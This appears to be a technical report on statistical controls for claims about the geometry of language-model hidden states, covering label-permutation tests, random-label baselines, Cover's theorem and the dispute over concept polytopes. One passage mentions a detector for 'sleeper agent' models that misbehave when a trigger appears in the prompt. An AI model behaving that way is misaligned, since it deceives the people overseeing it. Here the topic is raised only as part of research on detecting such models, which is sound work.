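# Controls for claims about the geometry of neural-network representations: label permutation, random-label baselines, and checks across distance metrics, layers and quantisation

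## What a claim about representation geometry says, and how it can be wrong

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of d numbers for every token, where d is the network's width. This list is called the token's hidden state, or representation. It is also a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers can describe hidden states in terms of distances, directions, clusters and shapes. The study of these arrangements is called representation geometry.

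One of the best-known claims about representation geometry concerns truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave a model short statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and searched its hidden states for a representation of whether each statement was true. Such claims are easy to make and to get wrong, because hidden states have thousands of dimensions and the datasets often have only hundreds of examples. Patterns turn up in such data whether or not they have anything to do with truth.

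### From prompt to hidden state

To collect hidden states, a researcher runs the network once over a text and records the numbers at a chosen layer and token. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to the numbers from the layer before. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the hidden state after a layer as the token's input embedding (its starting vector) plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks through that layer. Even for a small model, the pipeline in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) stores 29 such vectors of 2,048 numbers each for every question.

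Most studies of true and false statements use the hidden state at the last token. Attention in these models only runs backwards, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole text. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) gives this reason, and all the statements in its datasets end in a full stop, so the last token is always the same. The alternative is to pool the hidden states of all tokens, either by averaging them or by keeping the largest value in each coordinate. Averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains, while taking the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers.

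The effect of pooling across tokens varies widely between studies. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn positive example gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) predicted harmful answers from the long reasoning traces of seven models. Their mean AUROC was 0.720 using the last token, 0.913 using averages over tokens and 0.925 using maxima. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and found a much smaller gap, with 0.7640 for the last token and 0.7799 for the best rule. In all six of Sadeghi and Becker's comparisons, scoring every token and keeping the highest score did worse than using the last token, by up to 0.10, but they had fitted the direction on last-token states, which favours the last token.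 Pooling is probably necessary for long reasoning traces but not for one-sentence statements, though this should be tested in each case.

Results can also depend on the prompt and the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained classifiers on bare statements and again on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles. Sadeghi and Becker detected truthfulness in a Llama model with an AUROC of 0.886 at layer 4, 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28.

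### An invented example

This report uses one example throughout, and both the example and its numbers are invented. A researcher writes 100 true and 100 false statements about cities and gives them to a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the same dimensions as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model of Poulis and colleagues. She records the hidden state at each statement's final full stop in every layer. Each layer gives a table of 200 rows and 4,096 columns, and all 32 layers give about 26 million numbers. She draws two conclusions from layer 14.

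One claim is that truth is decodable. A classifier she trained on 140 of the statements correctly labels 54 of the other 60, or 90%. The other claim is that false statements spread more unevenly than true ones. She measures how far each hidden state lies from the mean of its own group. Most of the false statements lie close to their mean, while a few lie far from it. Skewness, which is positive when a distribution has its long tail on the right, is 1.1 for the distances in the false group and 0.4 for those in the true group.

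### Four kinds of claim

Her classifier is a probe, a small model that predicts a property from hidden states while the network that produced them stays frozen. A linear probe has one weight per coordinate:

P(true) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant. Decodability is how well the probe does on examples outside its training set. It is a modest claim. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, stress that high accuracy shows the presence of information and leaves open whether later layers use it. Low accuracy does not prove absence either, since the probe may be too simple, and a more flexible probe creates the opposite problem, because it may compute the property itself from other features.

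Sadeghi and Becker's main result gives some support to that caution. They compared the directions that best detect truthfulness or sentiment with the directions that most change the model's output when added to the hidden state. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that most changed the output were closer to the difference between the two group means.

Saying that two groups lie apart is a stronger claim than saying that a probe can separate them. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the means of true and false statements differ only on one coordinate, by 1, and that each group has a standard deviation of 0.1 there. The other 4,095 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A probe that finds the one coordinate separates the groups almost without error. But two true statements typically lie about 90 units apart, and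 the group means only 1 unit apart, so anyone who looked at distances would see a single cloud. Supporting a claim of separation therefore requires comparing the gap between the means with the spread within the groups. Sometimes the gap is large. Barez and colleagues describe a detector with an AUROC above 0.99 for "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues, who built the detector, argued that triggered and ordinary inputs lay so far apart that many directions would have distinguished them.

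Claims about skewness are claims about shape, as are claims that hidden states form clusters or branch like a tree. A claim about shape can be false even when the property in question can be decoded from the hidden states. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that a single direction carries the truth value of statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, for facts the model has learned. It also rejects the idea that true and false statements form distinct clumps in three dimensions, because the centroid-separation ratios were 0.55, 0.51 and 0.48, and anything below 1 means overlap.

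A claim that two networks arrange inputs alike can be tested without labels. The researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and computes a similarity score. A local score, such as mutual k-nearest neighbours, finds the k closest neighbours of each input in each network and measures how much the two lists overlap. Global scores, such as centred kernel alignment, use the relations among all the inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used both kinds to re-examine the proposal that networks converge on one shared model of reality as they grow.

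### Held-out data, null hypotheses and p-values

Held-out data are examples that the researcher sets aside before fitting anything, including the preparatory steps. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* rescales the hidden states and compresses them to 16 dimensions before it trains a probe, and it fits both steps on the training portion alone. Related examples also have to stay on the same side of the split. Sadeghi and Becker split their truthfulness data by question because each question has about seven answers. In the invented example, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" belong on the same side, since otherwise what the probe learned about Paris in training can raise its accuracy on the held-out data.

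A null hypothesis states exactly what the data would be like if the claimed structure were absent. For a claim about decodability, the null hypothesis is that the labels "true" and "false" have no relation to the hidden states. Other claims need different null hypotheses. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles the labels to test decoding, but shuffles the coordinates separately within each experimental condition for its measures of shared coding directions. The second shuffle keeps the values in each condition but removes any direction the conditions share.

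The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers often estimate it by shuffling, that is, by recomputing the score K times on data with the relation broken. If b of the K shuffled scores equal or exceed the real one, the formula that Gröger and colleagues use gives

p = (1 + b) / (K + 1).

If 4 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. With K shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so it takes at least 20 shuffles to get below the customary threshold of 0.05. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a small p-value does not mean that the effect is large.

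A seemingly good score can also have a high p-value. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested probes on models of brain-wave recordings. In one analysis, a probe that distinguished Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia scored 0.670. It averaged 0.517 with shuffled diagnoses, but the shuffled scores varied widely (standard deviation 0.106), and the p-value was 0.099.

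### Five ways to be wrong

The analysis may overfit. A probe with 4,096 weights and 140 training statements can fit any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training set is not evidence that the representations encode those labels. Sadeghi and Becker also had fewer examples than dimensions, so their matrix of within-group variation had no inverse and they had to regularise it.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the held-out results can also cause overfitting. On 60 balanced statements, a probe that guesses averages 50% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and the best of 32 independent guessing probes would reach about 63%. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but a researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one still needs fresh data to measure its accuracy. Sadeghi and Becker checked for this by choosing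 the best direction on one held-out split and reporting results on another, and their comparison of layers barely changed. However, they had 2,938 held-out answers, and selection inflates accuracy less in a sample that large than in one of 60.

The statistic may be non-zero by construction. Gröger and colleagues prove that two unrelated networks have an expected neighbour overlap of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. For 10 neighbours and 200 inputs, that is about 0.05. The problem is worse for global scores because their baseline grows with the width of the networks, and reporting the best match among all pairs of layers (1,024 pairs for two 32-layer models) raises the score further. Nearly any division of 200 statements into two groups also produces some skewness gap, so the gap of 0.7 in the invented example means little until the researcher knows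 how large a gap arbitrary divisions produce.

The structure may be real but reflect a property other than the one claimed. For example, false statements might be longer than true ones or use rarer words. To check for such differences, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation, trains one classifier on text length and another on vocabulary before attributing anything to the hidden states. Poulis and colleagues found a less obvious case, in which probes that appeared to detect truth were detecting something else. Their probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4, but from layer 4 to layer 10 the same probes classified true statements as false and false ones as true when the statements contained "not" (AUROC near 0).

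The architecture can also produce structure. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe on the hidden states of a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found emotional responses in a dead fish.

A result may depend on one analytic choice, such as the layer. In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described a two-dimensional truth subspace in which one direction separates true from false regardless of negation and the other reverses when the statement is negated. They analysed only layer 12. Poulis and colleagues repeated the measurement throughout the network. At layer 12 the two directions explained similar shares of the truth-related variance, about 0.33 each, but at layer 7 the reversing direction explained 0.38 and the other 0.1. By the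 middle layers the reversing direction had weakened. The choice of similarity score can matter as much as the choice of layer. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, the convergence between networks largely disappeared from the global scores but remained in comparisons of neighbour lists.

Finally, the recorded hidden states may be distorted. Researchers often run large networks with 16 or fewer bits per number to save memory, and the rounding can shift the hidden states. Software faults can also change what gets recorded. One of Agarwal's 19 pooling rules was meant to select tokens by grammatical role, but the parser matched nothing, so the rule fell back to a plain average on every passage.

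No single check covers all of these failures. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) combines random category labels, an untrained network of the same architecture, a shuffled layer order, and several methods of projecting the data for plots. The table lists the checks that address each failure.

| Failure | In the invented example | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The analysis overfits | The probe memorises quirks of 140 statements | Held-out data, label-permutation test, control task |
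| The statistic is non-zero by construction | Arbitrary groups also differ in skewness | Random-label baseline |
| The structure comes from the text or the architecture | False statements are longer or use rarer words | Surface-text baseline, untrained-network baseline |
| The result depends on one analytic choice | The gap appears only at layer 14, or only with Euclidean distance | Other distance metrics, other layers |
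| The recording is distorted | Rounding moves a few hidden states far from the rest | Repeat extraction at higher numerical precision |

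## What theory predicts for data with no real structure

Suppose the 200 hidden states in the invented example were pure noise, each with 4,096 independent coordinates drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Such data are called isotropic Gaussian, which means that they are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. The labels "true" and "false" would then be unrelated to the hidden states, but the researcher would still find several patterns that look like structure, and the size of these patterns can be predicted mathematically.

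### A linear probe can fit any labels

A linear probe sorts points by the side of a hyperplane on which they fall, a hyperplane being the higher-dimensional version of a straight line in the plane. There are 2^m ways to give m points two labels. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of them a hyperplane can reproduce. His theorem requires points in general position. For hyperplanes through the origin of a d-dimensional space, *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) defines this to mean that every subset of d or fewer points is linearly independent, a condition that isotropic Gaussian points meet with probability one. The number of labellings, in the form that *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives, is

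C(m, d) = 2 × [ binom(m−1, 0) + binom(m−1, 1) + … + binom(m−1, d−1) ],

where binom(m−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m − 1.

Cover's proof, which *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines, adds one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first m points that some hyperplane achieves. If such a hyperplane can pass through the new point, a slight tilt either way puts the point on either side, and the old labelling yields two new ones. If not, the new point can only fall on one side, and the old labelling yields one. A hyperplane that has to pass through a given point has one dimension less to move in, so C(m, d−1) of the old labellings yield two. Hence

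C(m+1, d) = C(m, d) + C(m, d−1).

The probe's constant b, or bias, lets the hyperplane lie away from the origin. It acts like an extra coordinate that equals 1 for every point, so the sum runs up to binom(m−1, d), the same sum that *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves as an upper bound for any set of points. In the plane, the formula gives all 8 labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. For the corners of a square, the two impossible labellings give diagonally opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different labels.

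When m is at most d + 1, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and comes to 2^m. A linear probe of width 4,096 with a bias can therefore fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position. The researcher's training set, with 140 statements, is far below this limit.

Above 4,097 points, the share of labellings that a hyperplane can fit falls slowly at first and then abruptly. It is exactly half at 8,194 points. Under the normal approximation in the university notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a hyperplane can fit all but about 4 labellings in a million at 7,800 points, and only about 6 in a million at 8,600. If the data are first compressed to 16 dimensions, a hyperplane can fit fewer than one in 10^20 of the labellings of 140 points, so a perfect fit there would be informative, provided the compression did not use the labels.

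Real data may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are then separable. For instance, a probe cannot give opposite labels to two identical hidden states. But different statements probably rarely produce identical hidden states, and points near but not exactly on a low-dimensional surface can still be in general position. A probe that separates such points relies on tiny differences, which may not recur in new data. Cover's theorem does not apply to new data. With random labels, expected held-out accuracy is 50% however well the probe fits its training set.

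### The separation that random labels produce

The researcher might skip the probe and simply compare the two group means. With n statements per group, each coordinate of a group mean has variance 1/n, so each coordinate of the difference between the means has variance 2/n. Adding up d coordinates gives an expected squared length of 2d/n. In high dimensions the length varies little around the square root of this value, so

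distance between the means ≈ √(2d/n) = √(8,192/100) ≈ 9.05.

The standard deviation of this distance is about 0.1, so nearly every random split of fresh noise into two groups of 100 gives a distance close to 9.

If she projects the hidden states onto the line through the two means, she would see two bell curves 9 standard deviations apart, with no overlap. For Gaussian data, the deviations of the points from their group mean are independent of that mean, so each group keeps a standard deviation of about 1 along this line. The distances between individual points would not show this separation, because they are all close to √(2d), whatever the labels.

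A fitted direction can separate the two groups even further. Since there are only 200 points and 4,097 parameters to fit, some choice of weights and bias gives every "true" point a score of exactly +1 and every "false" point exactly −1. The spread within each group is then zero, so the separation in standard deviations is infinite.

On new data, the expected separation is zero, because the direction depends only on the old points and new points have the same expected projection onto it whatever their labels. With 30 new statements per group, the difference between the projected means would vary around zero with a standard deviation of √(2/30), or about 0.26. The in-sample gap shrinks only slowly as more statements are collected, and getting it down to 1 standard deviation would take 8,192 statements in each group.

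### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. If the directions are random and independent, we can treat one as the first coordinate axis, by symmetry. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, so that value is 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and 95% of cosines lie within about 0.03 of zero.

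*Modern GLOM* (2026) states the same result as a theorem and adds that the probability of a cosine beyond any fixed size falls exponentially with d. The angle of almost 90 degrees that Poulis and colleagues measured between two truth directions is therefore compatible with the directions being unrelated, and is not evidence of a special arrangement. Departures from orthogonality are more informative, because in isotropic data of this width a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

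### The dispute over concept polytopes

This became the subject of a public dispute after *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) described how a model represents concepts such as "animal", "mammal" and "bird". According to Park and colleagues' page, the paper won a best-paper award at a 2024 workshop on interpretability and was an oral presentation at ICLR 2025.

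Park and colleagues studied unembedding vectors rather than hidden states. A language model has one unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state gives the token's score as the next word. Gemma-2B, their main model, has about 256,000 such vectors of 2,048 numbers each. They first whitened the vectors by subtracting the mean and rescaling the space to make the variance equal in every direction. They then estimated one vector for each of 957 noun and verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

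Their theory makes two predictions about these category vectors. The vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, are the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. And a parent category is orthogonal to what distinguishes its child from it:

v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0.

The reasoning is that making "animal" more likely should not change the balance between mammals and other animals. Both patterns appeared in Gemma.

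In the ICLR 2025 blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the published code on material where the patterns should not appear. Five nonsense categories of around 100 unrelated objects each also formed polytopes and showed the orthogonality. Animal categories did too when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones. In a set of emotion words, "joy" appeared orthogonal to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They concluded that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

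The objection is hard to dispute for polytopes, because any three points not on a line form a triangle, any four not in a plane form a tetrahedron, and random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never fall on a common line or plane in this way. The stronger prediction was that the words of each category gather at its corner. One reader of the critics' earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got such shapes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The size of the shape may therefore be informative.

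The argument about orthogonality is more complicated, because near-orthogonality of random vectors does not by itself produce the pattern. If v and w are unrelated vectors of equal length, w · (v − w) is not zero but minus the squared length of w, and the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71. What produces a zero is overlap between the categories. Golechha and colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six tokens that whitening has made exactly orthogonal, and invent a hierarchy over them. Let a, b and c be the unit vectors of three tokens in a made-up parent category, and let a alone be its child. The parent's vector is (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with a is 1/3, and so is its squared length, so the parent is exactly orthogonal to the difference. (The post uses the sum a + b + c, for which this relation fails. The average is what Park and colleagues' own scaling requires.)

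One of the original authors replied in the comments on the earlier post, agreeing that the first experiments had too few baselines and pointing to a second version of the paper that added more. The author also disputed the plot of joy and sadness, which did not include an estimate of the vector for joy. Estimating both vectors from the critics' word lists gave a cosine of 0.22 between them. In 2,048 dimensions that is about ten times the standard deviation for random directions, so the two vectors are similar rather than orthogonal. This fits the theory, in which both share a component for emotion.

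The new baselines vary in strength, and one of them rules out very little. In it, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosines moved far from zero, and they took this as evidence that the orthogonality was not a by-product of high dimensions. But unrelated vectors of equal length would give a cosine of −0.71 anyway.

Another baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which destroys meaning but keeps each child category inside its parent, and the orthogonality remained. Park and colleagues explain why in an appendix, using averages of random vectors as in the six-token example. To remove the effect, they estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's sample no longer lay wholly inside its parent's. The real vectors stayed close to orthogonal, but the shuffled ones now had cosines of around −0.2, which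 they call highly nontrivial in so many dimensions.

The same arithmetic explains that value. For averages of random vectors, 70% samples give a cosine of about −0.24 when the child contains half of its parent's words and −0.10 when it contains a tenth. The shuffled vectors shift because two random samples have nothing in common except the words they happen to share. The real vectors do not shift much, presumably because words in a real category share a direction that appears in both samples. Real categories do differ from random ones in this respect, and the results for nonsense categories do not refute that.

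Held-out words provide more direct evidence. Park and colleagues projected words onto category vectors, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. If a category vector is the average of its words, the words used to compute it score 1 on average, whatever they mean. This isn't guaranteed for held-out members, which scored close to 1 in the real data and close to 0 after shuffling. Sibling categories, such as mammal and bird, also had similar vectors in the real data and nearly orthogonal ones after shuffling.

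The paper's intervention test is weaker. Adding the normalised plant-to-animal direction to the final hidden state changed the difference in score between animal and plant words by 5.1 on average, and the difference between reptiles and mammals by only −0.06. Adding the directions for two other contrasts changed their target differences by 9.8 and 14.4. These changes are dot products between the direction and the word vectors, and Park and colleagues fitted the directions on all the words, with no held-out set. Two random sets of 50 words, the smallest size they allowed, would lie about 9 apart in sample by the formula √(2d/n). The figures for the target categories therefore can't count as evidence without a baseline from random sets.

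In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) call the hierarchical geometry "real and robust", but argue that it does not require a mechanism specific to hierarchy. They built artificial word vectors from one assumption, that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. Those vectors showed the same near-orthogonality between parent and child as Gemma's. Their shuffled-parent baseline has the weakness described above, but they also ran a better test. For small trees of 15 words, they compared the main directions of variation that their theory predicts with those of the actual word vectors. Two unrelated k-dimensional subspaces of a 15-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/15. The observed overlap was well above both this value and the overlap after shuffling the words.

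The dispute leaves the polytope claim with little support, because almost any set of categories passes the polytope test. The claim that categories share directions has survived better controls. Neither result necessarily holds for hidden states in the middle of a network. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues examined only the unembedding layer and concepts that fit in a single token.

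### Real hidden states are not isotropic or independent

The formulas above assume equal variance in every direction, but in real representations the variance differs greatly between directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) examined features extracted from a language model by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting hidden states into simpler parts. The variances of this cloud of features along its main directions followed a power law, with large variances in a few directions and progressively smaller ones in the rest.

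The effect on the predictions can be large. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the main directions, the separation and the cosines depend approximately on an effective dimension,

d_eff = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

which takes the place of d in both formulas. It equals d when all the variances are the same. Suppose instead, as an invented case, that the variances of the 4,096 directions fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Then d_eff is only about 48. Random labels on 100 statements per group would separate the means by roughly 1 standard deviation instead of 9, and random directions with the same pattern of variances would have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.14 instead of 0.016. A researcher who relied on the isotropic formulas would dismiss a real separation of 3 standard deviations as noise and take a cosine of 0.1 for a discovery. Cover's theorem still applies,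 because no direction has zero variance. Hidden states also tend to point in similar directions (anisotropy), which raises the average cosine above zero.

Textbook values are still unsafe to use after whitening the data. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) shows that when the mean and covariance come from the same sample, the whitened points have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and an average squared length of exactly d, the number of dimensions, whatever the original data looked like. This changes some values even for Gaussian data. With 5,000 Gaussian points in 768 dimensions, the standard deviation of the points' distances from the centre was 0.649 after whitening, against a theoretical 0.707. In the paper's words, "a distributional claim needs a matched null", meaning a comparison that goes through the same processing as the real data.

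Dependence between examples, by contrast, increases the separation expected by chance. Suppose the researcher compares European with Asian cities, using 10 statements about each of 10 cities per group. If statements about the same city had identical hidden states, she would effectively have 10 examples per group rather than 100, and the chance gap in isotropic data would rise from 9 to about 29.

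No formula accounts for all these departures at once. The same is true of the skewness of distances, which also depends on how the variances are distributed. The researcher therefore has to compute the null distribution from her own hidden states, keeping their variances and correlations unchanged and randomising only the labels, while preserving any grouping in the data.

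## Label-permutation tests of probes

A label-permutation test produces a null distribution for a probe's score. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "true" and "false" and repeats the whole analysis a few hundred times. The resulting scores show how well the method does when the labels are unrelated to the representations.

Comparing a probe's accuracy with 50% can mislead, because chance is not always 50%. Suppose a researcher has 100 true and 100 false statements, and holds out one at a time while training on the other 199. When the held-out statement is true, the training set has 99 true statements and 100 false ones; when it is false, the counts are reversed. A probe that learned only which label is more common in the training set would score 0%.

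Other scores have no obvious chance level. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, gave language models prompts that describe a statistical finding and name a causal claim. A probe classified the finding as favouring the claim, challenging it, leaving it unresolved or concerning a different claim. The test prompts came in 49 pairs that shared a finding but not a claim, and a pair counted only if the probe got both prompts right. Guessing evenly among the four labels would get about 3 pairs right. Guessing evenly among the three labels other than "unresolved", which is never the right answer in the test set, would get about 5. Shuffling the labels gives an estimate of chance performance without requiring an assumption about how the probe guesses.

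### The procedure

1. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and record the score on held-out examples.
2. Shuffle the labels. Keep the number of examples in each class, and respect any groups in the data.
3. Repeat every step that used the labels, such as selecting coordinates, tuning the probe and fitting it.
4. Score the new probe in the same way as the real one.
5. Do steps 2 to 4 K times and compute p = (1 + b)/(K + 1), where b is again the number of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one.

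The network itself runs only once, because shuffling does not change the hidden states. That makes the test cheap even for large models.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the researcher's probe at layer 3 labels only 41 of the 60 held-out statements correctly, or 68%. She shuffles the labels 999 times, and 3 of the shuffled runs do at least as well. Then p = 4/1,000 = 0.004. At layer 14, where the probe gets 54 right, no shuffled run does as well, so p = 1/1,000 = 0.001.

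*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) reports a label-permutation test on 636 short sentences. Each sentence had a score from −5 (despair, self-blame) to 5 (compassion, peace) and belonged to one of seven ordered tiers. Zhao compared five representations, four from sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector, and one from layer 24 of a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The probes for the scores reached an R², the share of variance explained by the predictions, of 0.632 to 0.791. The probes for the tiers reached a weighted F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, of 0.568 to 0.715. In 200 shuffles of the labels, no result matched the one from the real labels for any of the five representations.

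Each of those scores is an average over 20 random divisions of the sentences into training and test sets. The divisions reuse the same sentences, so their scores are not independent. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) discusses the same problem in cross-validation, where confidence intervals that ignore the overlap can be too narrow. If the scores from any two divisions had a correlation of 0.5, for example, an average of 20 would be about as precise as an average of two independent scores. The permutation test avoids this problem because Zhao used the same 20 divisions for every shuffle, so the shuffled averages contain the same overlap as the real one.

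### Repeating every step that used the labels

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the hidden states are pure noise, and the researcher uses all 200 labels to pick the 50 coordinates (out of 4,096) on which true and false statements differ most. She then splits the data, trains a probe on those 50 coordinates and tests it on the 60 held-out statements. Because she used the held-out labels to choose the coordinates, the true and false held-out statements differ on them too. By a rough calculation, a simple probe that assigns each statement to the nearer group mean would get nearly 90% right.

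If she shuffles the labels but keeps the same 50 coordinates, the shuffled probes score about 50% and she gets the smallest possible p-value from noise. If she selects the coordinates again after each shuffle, the shuffled probes also score nearly 90%, and the p-value is no longer small. Repeating the whole analysis for each shuffle therefore keeps the p-value valid even when the analysis has a leak. The original 90% would still be a bad estimate of decodability, and to fix that she would need to select the coordinates using only the training statements.

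Steps that don't use the labels don't need to be repeated after each shuffle. Kong and Li rescaled every coordinate to the same mean and spread before training, and in their main tests they kept this rescaling for all 1,000 shuffles. They had also fixed the probe's penalty, which keeps its weights small, before they looked at the test set.

In another analysis, Kong and Li did tune the penalty. For each of nine types of statistical finding, they removed that type from the training data, chose among five penalties by six-fold cross-validation, and tested the probe on the removed type. Each type took 30 fits for tuning and one final fit, or 279 fits for all nine. They repeated the tuning inside every shuffle, which comes to about 279,000 fits. These take fairly little compute because each fit involves at most 128 stored hidden states. The probe got both prompts right in 20 of the 49 pairs,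 and p was 0.001.

Zhao chose layer 24 of the language model after a preliminary sweep that used the labels, partly to measure how well probes recovered the scores. The permutation test kept the representations fixed, so it did not repeat the layer selection for each shuffle. Choosing the best layer can by itself produce a low p-value. It probably made little difference here, because probes performed far better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, and the four sentence-embedding models passed the test without a sweep over layers.

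### Why the p-value is never zero

If the null hypothesis is true, the real labels are another random arrangement, so the real score and the K shuffled scores are K + 1 draws from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, the real score is the highest with probability 1/(K + 1), which is the value the formula gives when b = 0.

The more obvious formula, b/K, would give p = 0 when no shuffle scores as high as the real labels, implying that chance can't produce such a score. But in pure noise, the real score comes out on top in one of every K + 1 analyses on average, so a researcher using 19 shuffles would report p = 0 in one analysis out of 20. If she instead tests every possible arrangement of the labels, p still can't be zero, because the real arrangement is one of them and always matches its own score. Ties count against the claim, which matters when accuracy is measured on 60 statements because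 it can take only 61 values.

When a p-value is at its minimum, its size therefore depends on the number of shuffles rather than the strength of the evidence. With 200 shuffles, the minimum is 1/201, or 0.00498. Zhao reports this value for all five representations and both kinds of label. The smallest sentence-embedding model, with an R² of 0.632, has the same p-value as the best, with 0.791. In the invented example, a probe that guessed would get at least 54 of 60 independent statements right about 5 times in 100 billion, but a test with 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001.

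The minimum p-value matters most when there are several tests. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For Zhao's ten tests it gives 10 × 0.00498 = 0.0498, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With an eleventh test, every corrected p-value would have been above 0.05, however high the scores were. Kong and Li used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. Their three language models each had p = 1/1,001 for the number of pairs, which became 0.003 after correction.

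Too few shuffles also make a borderline result unstable. With K shuffles, the standard deviation of an estimated p-value is about √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the exact value. If p is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.015 with 200 shuffles and 0.007 with 1,000, so two researchers with the same data could easily get p-values on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Running more shuffles reduces this variation and usually requires only more computing time.

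### Exchangeability in grouped data

Label-permutation tests assume exchangeability, which means that every permitted shuffle of the labels is equally likely under the null hypothesis. This is reasonable for 200 unrelated statements. It fails when examples come in related groups, unless the shuffle takes those groups into account. Such groups include paraphrases of one fact, sentences built from one template, and recordings of one patient.

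When all the examples in a group share a label, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole groups, so that each group still has a single label. In the earlier comparison of European and Asian cities, there were 10 statements about each of 20 cities. In the extreme case where statements about the same city have identical hidden states, noise alone puts the European and Asian means about 29 apart. Shuffling the labels of the 200 statements individually splits up the cities and gives distances of only about 9, so the observed 29 would wrongly look like overwhelming evidence of a difference. Shuffling the labels of the 20 cities gives distances of about 29, which matches the distance produced by noise. Probe accuracy has the same problem, because a probe can recognise a city from its training data.

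*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* compares Alzheimer's disease with frontotemporal dementia using 11,267 short segments of brain-wave recordings. If the segments were independent, scores under shuffled diagnoses would have a standard deviation of about 0.005. The actual standard deviation was 0.106, about 20 times as large, which suggests that the diagnoses were shuffled between whole patients, not individual segments. The real score of 0.670 was therefore only 1.4 standard deviations above the shuffled mean of 0.517 (p = 0.099). With a standard deviation of 0.005, it would have been about 30 standard deviations above.

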